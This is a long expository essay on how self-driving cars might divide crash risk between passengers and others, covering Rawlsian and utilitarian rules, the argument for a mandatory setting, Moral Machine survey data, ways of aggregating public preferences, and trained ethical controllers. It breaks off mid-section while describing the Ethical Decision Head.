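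But Rawls did not think maximin was right for every choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he gave three conditions for using it: people have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, the safe option guarantees an acceptable result, and the alternatives could lead to unacceptable ones. He later treated the first condition as the least important. In the crash with three passers-by, the supposedly safe option leaves each of them with a 60% chance of dying, so it hardly meets the second condition. Rawls also relied on a society choosing its basic principles only once, whereas a crash rule applies repeatedly, and the same person may be crossing the road one day and standing beside it the next. For people who change places, the utilitarian rule lowers everyone's risk over time, so the equal-chance objection seems stronger than Leben's reply.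 The case for the Rawlsian rule is stronger where the same people, such as motorcyclists, are usually the most exposed.

Leben has since given the number of people at risk a small role. Under his original version, a car that had to choose between killing one person and killing five, all with the same near-certainty, would in effect choose at random. He concluded that this way of handling ties was a mistake, because it could be indifferent between two outcomes even when one was better for somebody and worse for nobody. His revised rule removes one equally badly-off person from each side and compares those who remain, so the car saves the five. The number of people matters only when the worst risks are exactly equal, so it has no effect if the worst risk is 98% on one side and 99% on the other. Estimated probabilities will almost never match exactly unless engineers round them.

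No knob setting gives the Rawlsian result, because *x* changes the weights but the car still adds up the weighted risks. A passenger who wanted to protect the worst-off person would need a different rule. Leben expects that a utilitarian car would have fewer collisions overall and that a Rawlsian car might have fewer fatal ones. He proposes testing this in simulations with millions of encounters.

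### The same preference as an angle

Researchers who design driving software often express a similar balance as an angle. They borrow it from social psychology, where social value orientation measures how much a person values other people's welfare compared with their own. With an angle *φ*, the formula is

total utility = cos *φ* × own utility + sin *φ* × others' utility

At 0° the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so only the person's own utility counts. At 90° only other people's utility counts, and at 45° both count equally. *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving* (2024) calls 0° egoistic, 90° altruistic and 45° prosocial.

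To convert a passenger weight into an angle, the ratio between the two weights has to stay the same:

tan *φ* = (1 − *x*) / *x*

For *x* = 0.6 this is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.667, and the angle is about 34°. The cosine and sine of 34° are roughly 0.83 and 0.56. They don't add up to 1, but the cosine is still about one and a half times the sine, so the car ranks its options in the same order. An impartial setting gives an angle of 45°, and the extreme setting of 0.99 gives about 0.6°.

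The full scale is a circle, and some angles give other people's welfare a negative weight, which describes someone who wants others to do worse. Driving researchers usually leave these out. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025), which uses the formula to infer how willing other drivers are to yield, uses only angles between 0° and 90°. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) allows only 0° to 45°, so a nearby human driver never counts for more than the automated car's own side. On the knob, this limit would keep *x* at 0.5 or above. A legal cap on selfishness would instead restrict values above 0.5.

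Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, built the angle into a simulated car that learned to drive by trial and error. The car travelled along a straight road, 60 metres long and 6 metres wide, while one pedestrian tried to cross. It could speed up or brake but not steer. Its reward function, the rule that scores what it does, had two parts. The car's part, multiplied by the cosine of the angle, gave 40 points for reaching the end of the road, took away 100 for a collision and encouraged speed. The pedestrian's part, multiplied by the sine, gave points when the pedestrian crossed briskly in front of the car at a comfortable distance.

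The researchers used two learning algorithms to train cars at 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°. At 0° the car accelerated to get past before the pedestrian could cross. At 80° it slowed early to let the pedestrian go first. The average closest distance between them increased with the angle. None of the cars hit the pedestrian in two sets of 1,000 test runs, even though the pedestrian in one set ignored the car. That is encouraging, but 1,000 runs without a collision are statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three collisions per thousand runs, which would be disastrous on a real road.

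Crosato and colleagues put the collision penalty in the car's own part of the reward, which has its full weight at 0°, so the selfish car also stopped for the pedestrian who ignored it. Turning the angle toward altruism reduces this explicit penalty for hitting someone, from 100 points at 0° to about 17 at 80°, where the cosine is 0.17. In this design, the angle mainly controls who waits for whom, so an angle of 34° doesn't mean that the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as the pedestrian's. For it to mean that, engineers would have to put the passenger's risk of death in one part of the reward and the pedestrian's in the other.

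Choosing an angle also did not guarantee the matching behaviour. In early training, even cars with angles close to 90° drove aggressively, because the simulated pedestrian was so cautious that the cars rarely learned that braking could earn points. The team solved this by using a reckless pedestrian, who always crossed, for the first half of training. A passenger who set the angle with a knob would therefore be relying on the car's training as well as on the angle. Each trained car had a fixed angle, so changing it meant switching to a different controller. Crosato and colleagues plan to test whether one controller can take the angle as an input, which a continuous knob would need.

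The best angle for courtesy may depend on who else is on the road. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) holds that an angle somewhere between the two extremes gives the best overall result. In a crossing game between a vehicle and a pedestrian, *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) recommends that the two players' angles add up to about 90°. Two very accommodating players delay each other, and two aggressive ones risk a collision. A car could follow this advice by adjusting its courtesy to each encounter while keeping the passenger's weight on lives fixed.

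### What one number leaves out

Every third party has the same weight, 1 − *x*, whatever they are doing. Suppose one person has run into the road and would face a 90% risk if the car went straight, while another is on the pavement and would face an 80% risk if it swerved. The car drives onto the pavement at any setting below 1. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that it should not. In his view, a car may swerve around someone in its path only if this puts nobody else at risk, because people need safe spaces and there are limits on what may be done to reduce casualties. A passenger who agreed with him could not express this rule with the knob.

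Using probabilities of death can also penalise people for being careful. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, it will hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Jesse Kirkpatrick raised this objection in *Slate*, and Leben replies that such cases are too rare to make anyone give up a helmet, and that the software is not targeting the careful rider, because harming people is not its aim. The first reply is convincing, but the second is of little use to the rider, who is still hit because she wore a helmet. Both motorcyclists have the weight 1 − *x*, so changing the passenger's setting would not help her.

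Leben thinks a person's stated preference should replace a machine's default assumptions about her values if she understands the choice and makes it freely. He wants stricter checks when the person could lose more. By that standard, a passenger who asks for a very low *x* should have to show that she knows the car may kill her. A pedestrian, though, has no comparable chance to consent to a high *x*.

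The number also applies equally to everyone in the car. Suppose a mother chooses 0.2 because she would rather die than kill a stranger. Her daughter in the back seat gets the same 0.2, and one pedestrian counts for as much as four passengers. If the mother wants to give up her own protection but keep her daughter's, the car needs a separate weight for each seat.

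## The case for one setting required of every car

A passenger who turns the knob toward herself lowers her own risk and raises the risk of people outside the car. When she is on foot, other passengers who do the same raise her risk. In a 2017 article, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller use this to defend a mandatory setting. They argue that even someone who cares only about her own safety should want the state to take away her knob, as long as it takes away everyone else's too.

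### From private choice to a public rule

Gogoll and Müller start with the reasons for letting passengers choose. People in liberal societies disagree about morality, and these societies usually let them follow their own views, as with religion or diet. In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on the article, Pan (2022) calls this partitioning the moral decision space. A personal setting would extend the practice to cars, since the government arguably has no more moral authority than the manufacturers to make the choice.

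Unlike a person's diet, their ethics setting can kill a stranger. The same person may also be a passenger in one crash and a pedestrian in another. Gogoll and Müller therefore analyse the choice with game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They conclude that personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard example, police question two suspects separately, and each gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore betray, and they spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet.

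Choosing a setting that minimises harm is like keeping quiet in the prisoner's dilemma, and choosing a selfish one is like betraying the other prisoner. Pan gives the example of Johanna, a road user who is playing against everyone else in traffic. Even if she believes that all the others have chosen to minimise harm, she is safer in a car that puts her first, and the same is true for each of them. Gogoll and Müller expect people who start with a moral setting to switch once they notice that selfish people are taking advantage of them. In a passage that Bracanović quotes in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, they predict that eventually no passenger will be willing to die to save a larger group, and that road deaths will rise.

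Small groups often solve such problems without a government. Farmers who share a pasture notice who grazes too many animals, and they can shame that person or refuse to help at harvest. Gogoll and Müller think such informal sanctions are too weak among strangers in traffic. A pedestrian cannot see which setting an approaching car uses, and will probably never meet its passenger again. A fine or a higher insurance premium would be a stronger sanction, but somebody has to organise it.

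They also doubt that manufacturers could agree on a standard themselves, because carmakers are spread across the world and their customers would dislike it. A company that acts alone risks upsetting either the public or its buyers. According to *Whose Life Should Your Car Save?*, Mercedes indicated that its software would put passengers' safety first, but soon said this would not be its policy.

Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should bind manufacturers directly to an industry standard: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They expect people to accept this standard on reflection, including those who would have chosen a selfish setting, because it would lower everyone's risk of dying.

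### One passenger and five pedestrians

In their own example, as Pan presents it, one car carries two people and another carries one, and each car is equally likely to be the one whose setting determines who dies. A selfish setting saves the car's own occupants, so the crash kills either one person or two, an average of 1.5. A setting that minimises harm always results in one death. If each person is equally likely to be in any of the three seats, each has a 1/2 chance of dying in such a crash when cars are selfish, and a 1/3 chance when the harm-minimising setting is mandatory.

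An invented case with pedestrians shows the incentives more clearly. One passenger is in a car and five pedestrians are in the road. Going straight kills the five, and swerving kills the passenger. Johanna is equally likely to be any of the six. Her risk of dying when such a case occurs depends on her own setting and on everyone else's:

| Johanna's setting | Everyone else is impartial | Everyone else is selfish |
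|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 5/6 |
| Impartial | 1/6 | 1 |

If a person's car is the only selfish one, it protects her when she is the passenger, and other people's cars swerve to protect her when she is on foot. If all cars are impartial, she dies only when she is the passenger. If all are selfish, she dies whenever she is a pedestrian. If hers is the only impartial car, she dies whether she is the passenger or a pedestrian.

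Johanna's setting matters only when she is the passenger, which is one case in six. Switching to selfish therefore lowers her own risk by 1/6, whatever the others do, and raises the risk of each of the other five by 1/6. If all six people follow this reasoning and switch, each person's risk falls by 1/6 because of their own choice and rises by 5/6 because of the others' choices, so it goes from 1/6 to 5/6.

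### When the dilemma disappears

If there is only one pedestrian and both deaths are equally certain, Johanna gains nothing from regulation. When all cars are selfish, the pedestrian always dies, and she has a 1/2 chance of being the pedestrian, so her risk of dying is 1/2. When all cars are impartial and break the tie with a coin, her risk is also 1/2. She would still prefer to have the only selfish car, which would cut her risk to 1/4. But if everyone has a selfish car, nobody is worse off than under a mandatory setting.

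Even with one life on each side, the dilemma arises again if the risks are unequal. Suppose swerving has a 10% chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. Selfish cars all go straight, so someone equally likely to be the passenger or the pedestrian has a 45% chance of dying. If all cars were impartial, they would swerve, and that chance would fall to 5%. When a car with four passengers faces one pedestrian, selfish and impartial cars both protect the passengers, so a regulator has nothing to correct. The argument applies only when protecting the passengers causes more expected deaths than it prevents.

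The collective loss also depends on how selfish people are. Five pedestrians outweigh one passenger at any passenger weight below about 0.83. If everyone chose 0.6, every car would therefore swerve, and Johanna's risk would be 1/6, the same as under a mandatory impartial setting. A weight of 0.6 would also give the same result as the impartial setting for the 10% and 90% risks, where the threshold is 0.9. A legal cap of 0.6 on the knob would therefore remove most of the collective loss. The rest would come from cases in which the two risks are fairly close.

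The prisoner's dilemma is a better argument for limiting selfishness than for requiring one setting. It gives the state no reason to stop someone travelling alone from choosing to die in place of a single pedestrian, since that choice makes nobody else less safe. A defender of the single setting could answer that one value is easier to inspect than a range, and that self-interested passengers would all choose the most selfish setting allowed anyway. These practical advantages may be enough to justify a single setting, but they don't follow from the prisoner's dilemma.

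### Selfish choosers and frequent pedestrians

Gogoll and Müller assume that passengers would choose selfishly. Bracanović supports a similar assumption with a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. In the case with five pedestrians, however, only a passenger who values a stranger's life at less than a fifth of her own would prefer a car that doesn't swerve. In a representative German survey, Krügel and Uhl found that participants were willing to take risks themselves for the benefit of other road users, and they suggest that the conflict may be milder when harm is a risk rather than a certainty. But agreeing to a risk in a survey doesn't expose anyone to it, and the same people might choose differently when buying a car.

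The prediction that moral passengers would switch to a selfish setting is also less certain than it seems. If Johanna chose an impartial setting because she didn't want to kill five people, she still has that reason after she learns that others are selfish, because the five would still die if she switched. She might switch because she resents the unfairness, but then she would be content with an impartial setting if she knew that other people had one too. A mandatory setting would serve someone like her more by assuring her about others' settings than by constraining her own, and published figures on what people choose might provide some of that assurance.

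The other main assumption is that everyone is as often a pedestrian as a passenger, in the proportions of the example. Héder finds a similar assumption plausible. He favours a contractarian approach to self-driving cars, which holds that the right rules are the ones self-interested people would accept as a compromise. He expects a compromise to be easier to reach here than on other social questions, because the same person may walk in the morning, cycle during the day and take an autonomous cab in the evening.

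People do not divide their time equally between these roles. Suppose Johanna is the passenger in a share *s* of the cases she is involved in. Her risk is *s* when all cars are impartial and 1 − *s* when all are selfish, so the mandatory setting makes her safer only if *s* is below one half. It lowers the risk from 100% to 0 for someone who never travels by car, but raises it from 20% to 80% for someone who goes nearly everywhere by car and is the passenger in 80% of cases. With five pedestrians to each passenger, the setting can increase the risk for only a minority, but that minority could include people whose disabilities keep them from walking far.

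Self-interest alone therefore can't secure everyone's agreement. To agree, the heavy car user has to set aside what he knows about his own life, as people do behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* cites psychological research in which choices behind the veil often closely matched utilitarian ones, so he might well agree to minimise harm. But he would agree because the rule is fair rather than because it makes him safer. Someone who rejects impartial reasoning about his own life could refuse.

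A mandatory setting that kills a passenger may still have been in his interests. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that a new safety technology should be judged by the risks people face when they adopt it. They compare this to advising a friend to fly from Egypt to South Africa because flying is safer than going by boat, which is good advice even if the plane crashes. This reasoning works for everyone whose risk the rule lowers, but not for the man who is the passenger in 80% of cases.

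Some people also deny that passengers and pedestrians should count equally, no matter how often people switch between the two roles. One expert interviewed for *All things equal* was reluctant to let a small difference in numbers decide who lives, and pointed out that people who use self-driving cars take on a responsibility that pedestrians do not. Someone who agreed might want the state to require a passenger weight below 0.5.

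### What the required setting would be

Héder starts from the same contractarian premise as Gogoll and Müller but reaches a different rule, that the car should brake hard and never swerve. Its software cannot identify objects with certainty, and a pedestrian may jump in the same direction as the car. If cars were known to sacrifice their passengers, someone could also kill a passenger by stepping into the road. Yoo and Slavkovik model this kind of danger in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, where people with immoral intentions meet cars that give priority either to those inside the car or to those outside it.

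Under Héder's rule, a car that can't brake in time kills the five pedestrians in Johanna's case, just as it would under a selfish setting. He accepts that some people will die whom a human driver might have saved, but he expects a simple and well-known rule to change how people behave, as happened when cars first arrived and pedestrians gave up parts of the street but gained traffic lights. For his rule to match the impartial one in this example, better behaviour and harder braking would have to prevent four out of five such cases. That may be possible with adults who step out carelessly, but it is much less likely with small children.

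"Minimize the harm" also needs to be more specific. Gogoll and Müller leave open whether age should affect the weight of a life, and whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians or only people in vehicles. The second question matters in Johanna's case, because a rule that ignored pedestrians would always protect the passenger. Counting lives would also favour fuller cars. In the example with two cars, the person travelling alone always dies. Gogoll and Müller recognise that this could encourage people to share rides, which would be good for the environment, or even to pay someone to sit beside them, though they consider the latter highly unlikely.

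Germany has already legislated part of a mandatory setting. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving forbids cars to take personal characteristics into account when a risk to human life is unavoidable. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* points out that the law does not define those characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from someone obeying the rules. The law also does not clearly settle whether a car may consider how many people it would hit. According to the article, the law plausibly forbids this, given German objections to trading lives against one another on grounds of human dignity. A state that accepted the case for a single setting might therefore reject the one Gogoll and Müller recommend.

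### Safer cars that people won't buy

The main practical objection to a mandatory impartial setting is that it could lead to more deaths by delaying the switch from cars people drive themselves to safer self-driving ones. Bonnefon and colleagues raised this concern after their survey participants said they would be less willing to buy a self-driving car under such a rule.

Even a small loss of buyers could outweigh the benefit of the rule. Imagine a country with a million cars, where human-driven cars would cause 100 deaths a year. If all the cars were self-driving, they would cause 50 deaths with an impartial setting and 51 with one that puts passengers first. Suppose 60% of drivers would switch to the passenger-first car but only 55% to the impartial one:

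| Setting | Share who switch | Deaths from self-driving cars | Deaths from human-driven cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger-first | 60% | 30.6 | 40 | 70.6 |
| Impartial | 55% | 27.5 | 45 | 72.5 |

The impartial setting kills fewer people per car but more people overall. It would reduce total deaths only if at least 58.8% of drivers switched cars. These figures are invented, but the result is likely whenever unavoidable-harm cases are a small part of all crashes, because the setting affects only those cases while switching cars affects every crash.

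A mandatory setting stops Johanna from choosing a selfish self-driving car, but the prisoner's dilemma returns in another form as long as human driving is legal. She can still drive herself and swerve however she likes, which is more dangerous than riding in a selfish self-driving car.

In the master's thesis *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles*, Sell (2023) defends a mandatory utilitarian setting and expects it to improve public trust and acceptance. Greater trust could offset some of the lost sales, because pedestrians who feared cars that favor their passengers might otherwise press for restrictions on all self-driving cars. Sell concedes that none of the thesis's arguments proves that the utilitarian setting is best.

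### How much protection a regulator should allow

Feess and Muehlheusser model this trade-off as a game in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a working paper for the research network CESifo. A regulator chooses how strongly self-driving cars protect their passengers, and drivers decide whether to adopt one. Once a crash is unavoidable, the car should ideally minimise total harm, which the economists call ex post efficiency. Ex ante efficiency is the ideal before any crash, when drivers should switch to the safer technology. The regulator can't fully achieve both, because cars that minimise total harm attract fewer drivers. It therefore looks for the second-best level of passenger protection, meaning the best available when it can't make people switch.

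Feess and Muehlheusser find that a greater safety advantage can either raise or lower the best level of passenger protection, even though a safer car is easier to sell and so might seem to need less. The invented country shows why. Each million impartial cars there saves 50 lives a year compared with human driving, and each million passenger-first cars saves 49. Putting passengers first therefore saves more lives overall if it increases the number of people who switch by more than about 2% (50 / 49).

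Now suppose that self-driving cars become five times safer, causing 10 deaths with an impartial setting and 10.2 with a passenger-first one. They then save 90 and 89.8 lives, so protecting passengers is worthwhile if it increases the number of people who switch by only about 0.2%. This favours more protection, because each person who switches saves more lives and the passenger-first setting causes fewer extra deaths. But such a safe car would attract most drivers anyway, so passenger protection might bring in hardly anyone else, and this can matter more or less than the effects that favour protection.

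The best level of passenger protection also depends on how much drivers care about harm to others. The more they care, the less an impartial setting should put them off, and the less protection a regulator should need to offer. If drivers valued strangers' lives as much as their own, they would want the car to minimise harm, and there would be no trade-off. The third factor in the model is drivers' reluctance to adopt self-driving cars, for example because they enjoy driving. Passenger protection can help overcome that reluctance, but it puts pedestrians at greater risk. A government could instead subsidise impartial cars or tax human-driven ones.

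In the journal version, Feess and Muehlheusser (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, conclude that a regulator needs to set a rather high level of passenger protection to get more self-driving cars onto the road. They find a further benefit in that pedestrians and cyclists take more care when cars protect passengers more strongly. This resembles Héder's hope that people will adapt to a car that never swerves, and has the same weakness, since a child or a confused old man may not adapt. People outside the car would also have to be more careful so that people inside could be safer.

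A regulator could also require a setting between sacrifice and protection. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) examines cars that choose at random between saving the passenger and saving the larger group. Such a car might be easier to sell than one certain to sacrifice its passenger. If every car tossed a fair coin in Johanna's case, her risk would be 1/2, compared with 1/6 if all cars were impartial and 5/6 if all were selfish. Randomising would therefore triple her risk in each such case compared with impartial cars, and could be justified on safety grounds only if it persuaded enough people to give up driving.

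The adoption problem may be smaller for robotaxis, because riders mainly compare fares and waiting times. If they don't know the setting, or don't think about it for a ten-minute trip, a mandatory impartial rule would drive few of them away. Riders who did care could still book a human driver or take their own car, so the state would have to find out how many do.

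## The case for following public preferences

A state that requires one setting in every car still has to choose the setting. It could ask many people how cars should divide harm, combine their views and program the result. A passenger's opinion would then count once, like everyone else's, even if she is in the car that crashes.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Moral Machine experiment* that even if ethicists agreed on a rule, their work would be useless if citizens disliked it and refused to switch to self-driving cars. There is also a democratic reason to consult the public, since everyone on the road bears the risk. A third possible reason is that pooling many people's views might cancel out individuals' odd moral mistakes, a suggestion quoted by Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. Pooling would not correct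 mistakes that most people share.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues launched in June 2016, was the first attempt to collect such views on a large scale. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and each choice kills one group of one to five characters and spares another. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer, and each session has 13 dilemmas. The site collected 39.61 million decisions, in ten languages, from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

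The dilemmas vary nine factors, several at a time, so nobody has to answer a direct question about age or social status. The researchers instead estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over all the others. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the nine effects:

| Preference for sparing | Difference in the probability of being spared |
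|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young people over old people | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| People of higher social status over lower | 0.35 |
| Fit people over less fit people | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 |

A difference of 0.49 means that visitors choosing between a young group and an old one spared the young about 75% of the time. A difference of 0.10 means that they spared pedestrians rather than passengers about 55% of the time. The public was therefore almost evenly split on the one question that the ethical knob settles. Awad and colleagues consider this preference too weak to matter much for policy. They suggest the three strongest preferences as starting points for a discussion about rules for machines.

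In "The Moral Machine experiment", the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and people in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. The slight preference for pedestrians over passengers was about the same in all three clusters.

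A manufacturer that followed these results closely would need different software for different countries, and a car might have to change its rule at a border. But the results do not show precisely what people in each country want, because participants chose to take part and may not resemble their fellow citizens. Awad and colleagues note that the variation between countries matches known cultural differences, which suggests that the answers were not random. Even so, they warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive, and hope that governments will hold their own consultations.

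### What a forced choice measures

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore age or gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this affected the results. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one factor at a time, and gave some of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. This option did not mention killing, which could have made it more attractive, so they reworded it for a second study of 843 Americans. In the new version, the car would decide whom to kill without considering the factor being tested.

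| Choice | Two options only | "Treat equally" added | Reworded option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% equal | 92.6% equal |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% equal | 61.1% equal |
| More lives or fewer | 99.6% save more | 39.7% equal | 17.9% equal |

Most people who had seemed to want cars that favour women actually wanted cars that ignore gender. In the second study, 81.6% still preferred saving more lives. The published supplement printed this figure the wrong way round, and Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, suspected that a large majority had in fact chosen equality. Paulo and colleagues had already asked Bigman, who confirmed the error.

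In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answered with unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors. After making 13 decisions, these visitors could adjust nine sliders, one for each factor, and set any of them to the middle to show that they valued both sides equally. The preferences for humans, more lives, the young and people who cross legally remained strong. The preference for high social status disappeared, and the most common answer on passengers and pedestrians was to treat them equally. However, each slider started where the visitor's earlier decisions had placed it, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that some people kept it near that position to avoid contradicting themselves.

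It is also unclear what people meant by equality. A car can ignore age by following another rule, such as staying on course, or by choosing at random. A car that chose at random between a large group and a small one would kill the larger group half the time, which few of the people who chose equality may have intended.

These studies show that programming a car directly from forced choices is risky. They still support a few conclusions, because saving more lives was popular however researchers asked the question. Support for favouring people of high status was less reliable, since it appeared only when visitors had no explicit way to reject the idea.

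### Combining the answers into one rule

Noothigattu and colleagues were the first to turn Moral Machine data into a decision rule. They describe each possible outcome of a crash as a list of features, such as the number of victims and their ages. A learning algorithm estimates how much weight each voter gives to each feature, then averages the weights across all voters. In a crash, the car picks the outcome that scores highest under those averages. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their model of how people choose, many common voting rules would accept the same outcome, so it hardly matters which one engineers use. The car would use the decision rule only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do.

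"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" uses 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million voters, or about 14 per person, although it suggests collecting a few dozen from each. The estimate of any one voter's preferences is therefore rough, but much of the error should cancel out when the estimates are averaged.

Disagreement between groups does not cancel out in the same way. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a population with a majority and a minority, each of whose members all agree among themselves. They represent each group's weights as an arrow. If the arrows point the same way, the groups agree on everything, and if they point in opposite directions, the groups agree on nothing. Averaging produces an arrow somewhere between the two, and the minority's share of the disputed cases is

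(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the two groups)

Suppose the minority is 20% of the population. If the two groups' arrows are 90° apart, the groups disagree on half of all cases, and the average arrow lies 14° from the majority's. The minority wins 14/90, or about 16%, of the disputes. If the arrows are 150° apart, it wins only about 6%. The minority gets less than its 20% share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

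The result is worse if people answer strategically. A majority that knows how the minority will answer can exaggerate its own position until the average matches what it really wants. Feffer and colleagues find that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither can gain by changing its answer, the majority wins every dispute. Moral Machine visitors had little reason to exaggerate, but they might have one if a government announced that their answers would be used to program every car.

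But a simple majority vote on each case would also give the minority nothing. Averaging is better for minorities than that when people report their preferences honestly, so the objection applies more to making one rule for people who disagree than to averaging in particular. Feffer and colleagues discuss an alternative called randomised dictatorship, in which the system picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. The minority would get its proportional share of decisions and nobody would gain by lying, but a car's response to a crash would depend on a lottery.

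### An ethical goal function

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, used a much smaller survey with more detailed questions to build an ethical goal function, a formula that scores each possible action on its morally relevant features. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, mostly students, and excluded two who failed attention and consistency checks.

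Each participant read 24 scenarios and chose between two actions by the car, or declined to choose either. Six attributes described each action, each with four levels:

- Physical harm, from none to death.
- Psychological harm, up to severe trauma.
- Moral responsibility, meaning how far the victim caused the danger.
- Fair innings, meaning how much of a full life the victim has already had.
- Legality, meaning how seriously the car would break traffic law.
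- Environmental harm.

The function works in two stages. If one action risks at most a minor injury and the other risks a serious injury or death, the car takes the less harmful one. If both actions are in the same band of harm, the car adds up each action's weights for all six attributes, using one set of weights for severe cases and another for mild ones, and takes the action with the higher total. The researchers based the first stage on a pilot study in which physical harm dominated people's choices. The main survey could not test this stage because no question offered a choice between severe and mild harm.

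To estimate the weights, Gros and colleagues used a multinomial logit model, which assumes that people usually choose the action with the higher total but sometimes don't. Leaving aside those who decline to choose, the probability that someone picks action A over action B is

e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

A computer then searches for the weights that make the participants' actual choices most likely. For severe cases, the first fitted version included these:

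| Level | Weight |
|---|---|
| Serious injury | 0.455 |
| Death | −0.697 |
| Severe psychological trauma | −1.539 |
| Victim fully responsible for the danger | 0 |
| Victim not responsible | −1.90 |
| Severe traffic violation by the car | −1.87 |

Suppose one action would kill someone who was fully responsible for the danger, and the other would seriously injure someone who was not responsible at all. If everything else is equal, killing the responsible person scores −0.697 and injuring the other person scores 0.455 − 1.90 = −1.445, so the car kills the responsible person. The model predicts that about 68% of participants would make the same choice. Few legislators would want to defend that rule, and the participants might not endorse it if they heard it stated plainly. Several said they were unsure whether people who are to blame should be exposed to worse injuries.

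Many of the weights overlapped statistically, so Gros and colleagues dropped or merged some levels before testing how well the model predicted choices. They repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. It predicted 63.8% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the attributes mattered to people, but the model still got more than a third of the choices wrong, even when tested on the same kind of people it was fitted to.

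Part of the reason may be that the participants disagreed. Their answers scored 0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues attribute the low score to moral disagreement rather than careless answering, and suggest that future studies could identify groups with similar views and give each its own goal function. They also propose a feedback loop in which people watch simulated decisions, hear the reasons for them and say whether they approve, so that engineers can revise the weights. This would help with the complaint that survey answers are too hasty to guide a car, since people would be judging the decisions their answers led to.

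The function leaves out the number of people harmed and whether the victim is inside the car, both of which matter for dividing risk between passengers and third parties. Saving more lives was among the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, and some participants asked for harm to the car's occupants to be included. Only 8% of the sample relied mainly on a private car, so a weight for occupant harm estimated from the sample's answers would mostly reflect the views of people who walk, cycle or take public transport.

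### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, use human judgements to train a neural network instead of fitting a formula. The Ethical Decision Head is an add-on to a car's driving software that takes over when braking can't prevent a collision. It can keep the car on course, swerve left or swerve right. During training, a reward function scores each choice:

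total reward = 0.3 × base reward + 0.7 × learned reward + explicit ethical reward

The base reward covers basic safety and gives the network something to learn from before there is much human feedback. The learned reward comes from people's judgments about which of two paths was more ethical. A second network learns to give higher scores to the paths people preferred. If two paths have equal scores, it predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either, and if one scores two points higher, it predicts an 88% chance that the person prefers it.

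The explicit ethical reward is off by default, but researchers can switch it on to study the effect of a fixed moral rule. The utilitarian version is a penalty that grows with the number of pedestrians hit. The Kantian version subtracts 100 points if the car swerves into a pedestrian, on the principle that nobody should be used merely as a means, but subtracts nothing if the car hits someone while staying on course.

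The team wrote 200 collision scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, how many passengers it carries and how many pedestrians are in each possible path. A codebook gives the correct answer under each theory. The utilitarian answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, which is to swerve left in 100 scenarios, stay on course in 60 and swerve right in 40. The Kantian answer is always to stay on course. Two people checked that the codebook was clear enough to apply consistently. Two raters who had never studied these moral theories made the comparisons for the learned reward.

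The network learned by trial and error over two million steps. It tried an action, received a score and became more likely to repeat actions that scored higher than it had estimated. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much each round can change the network, so that one misleading batch of scores does not erase what it learned earlier.

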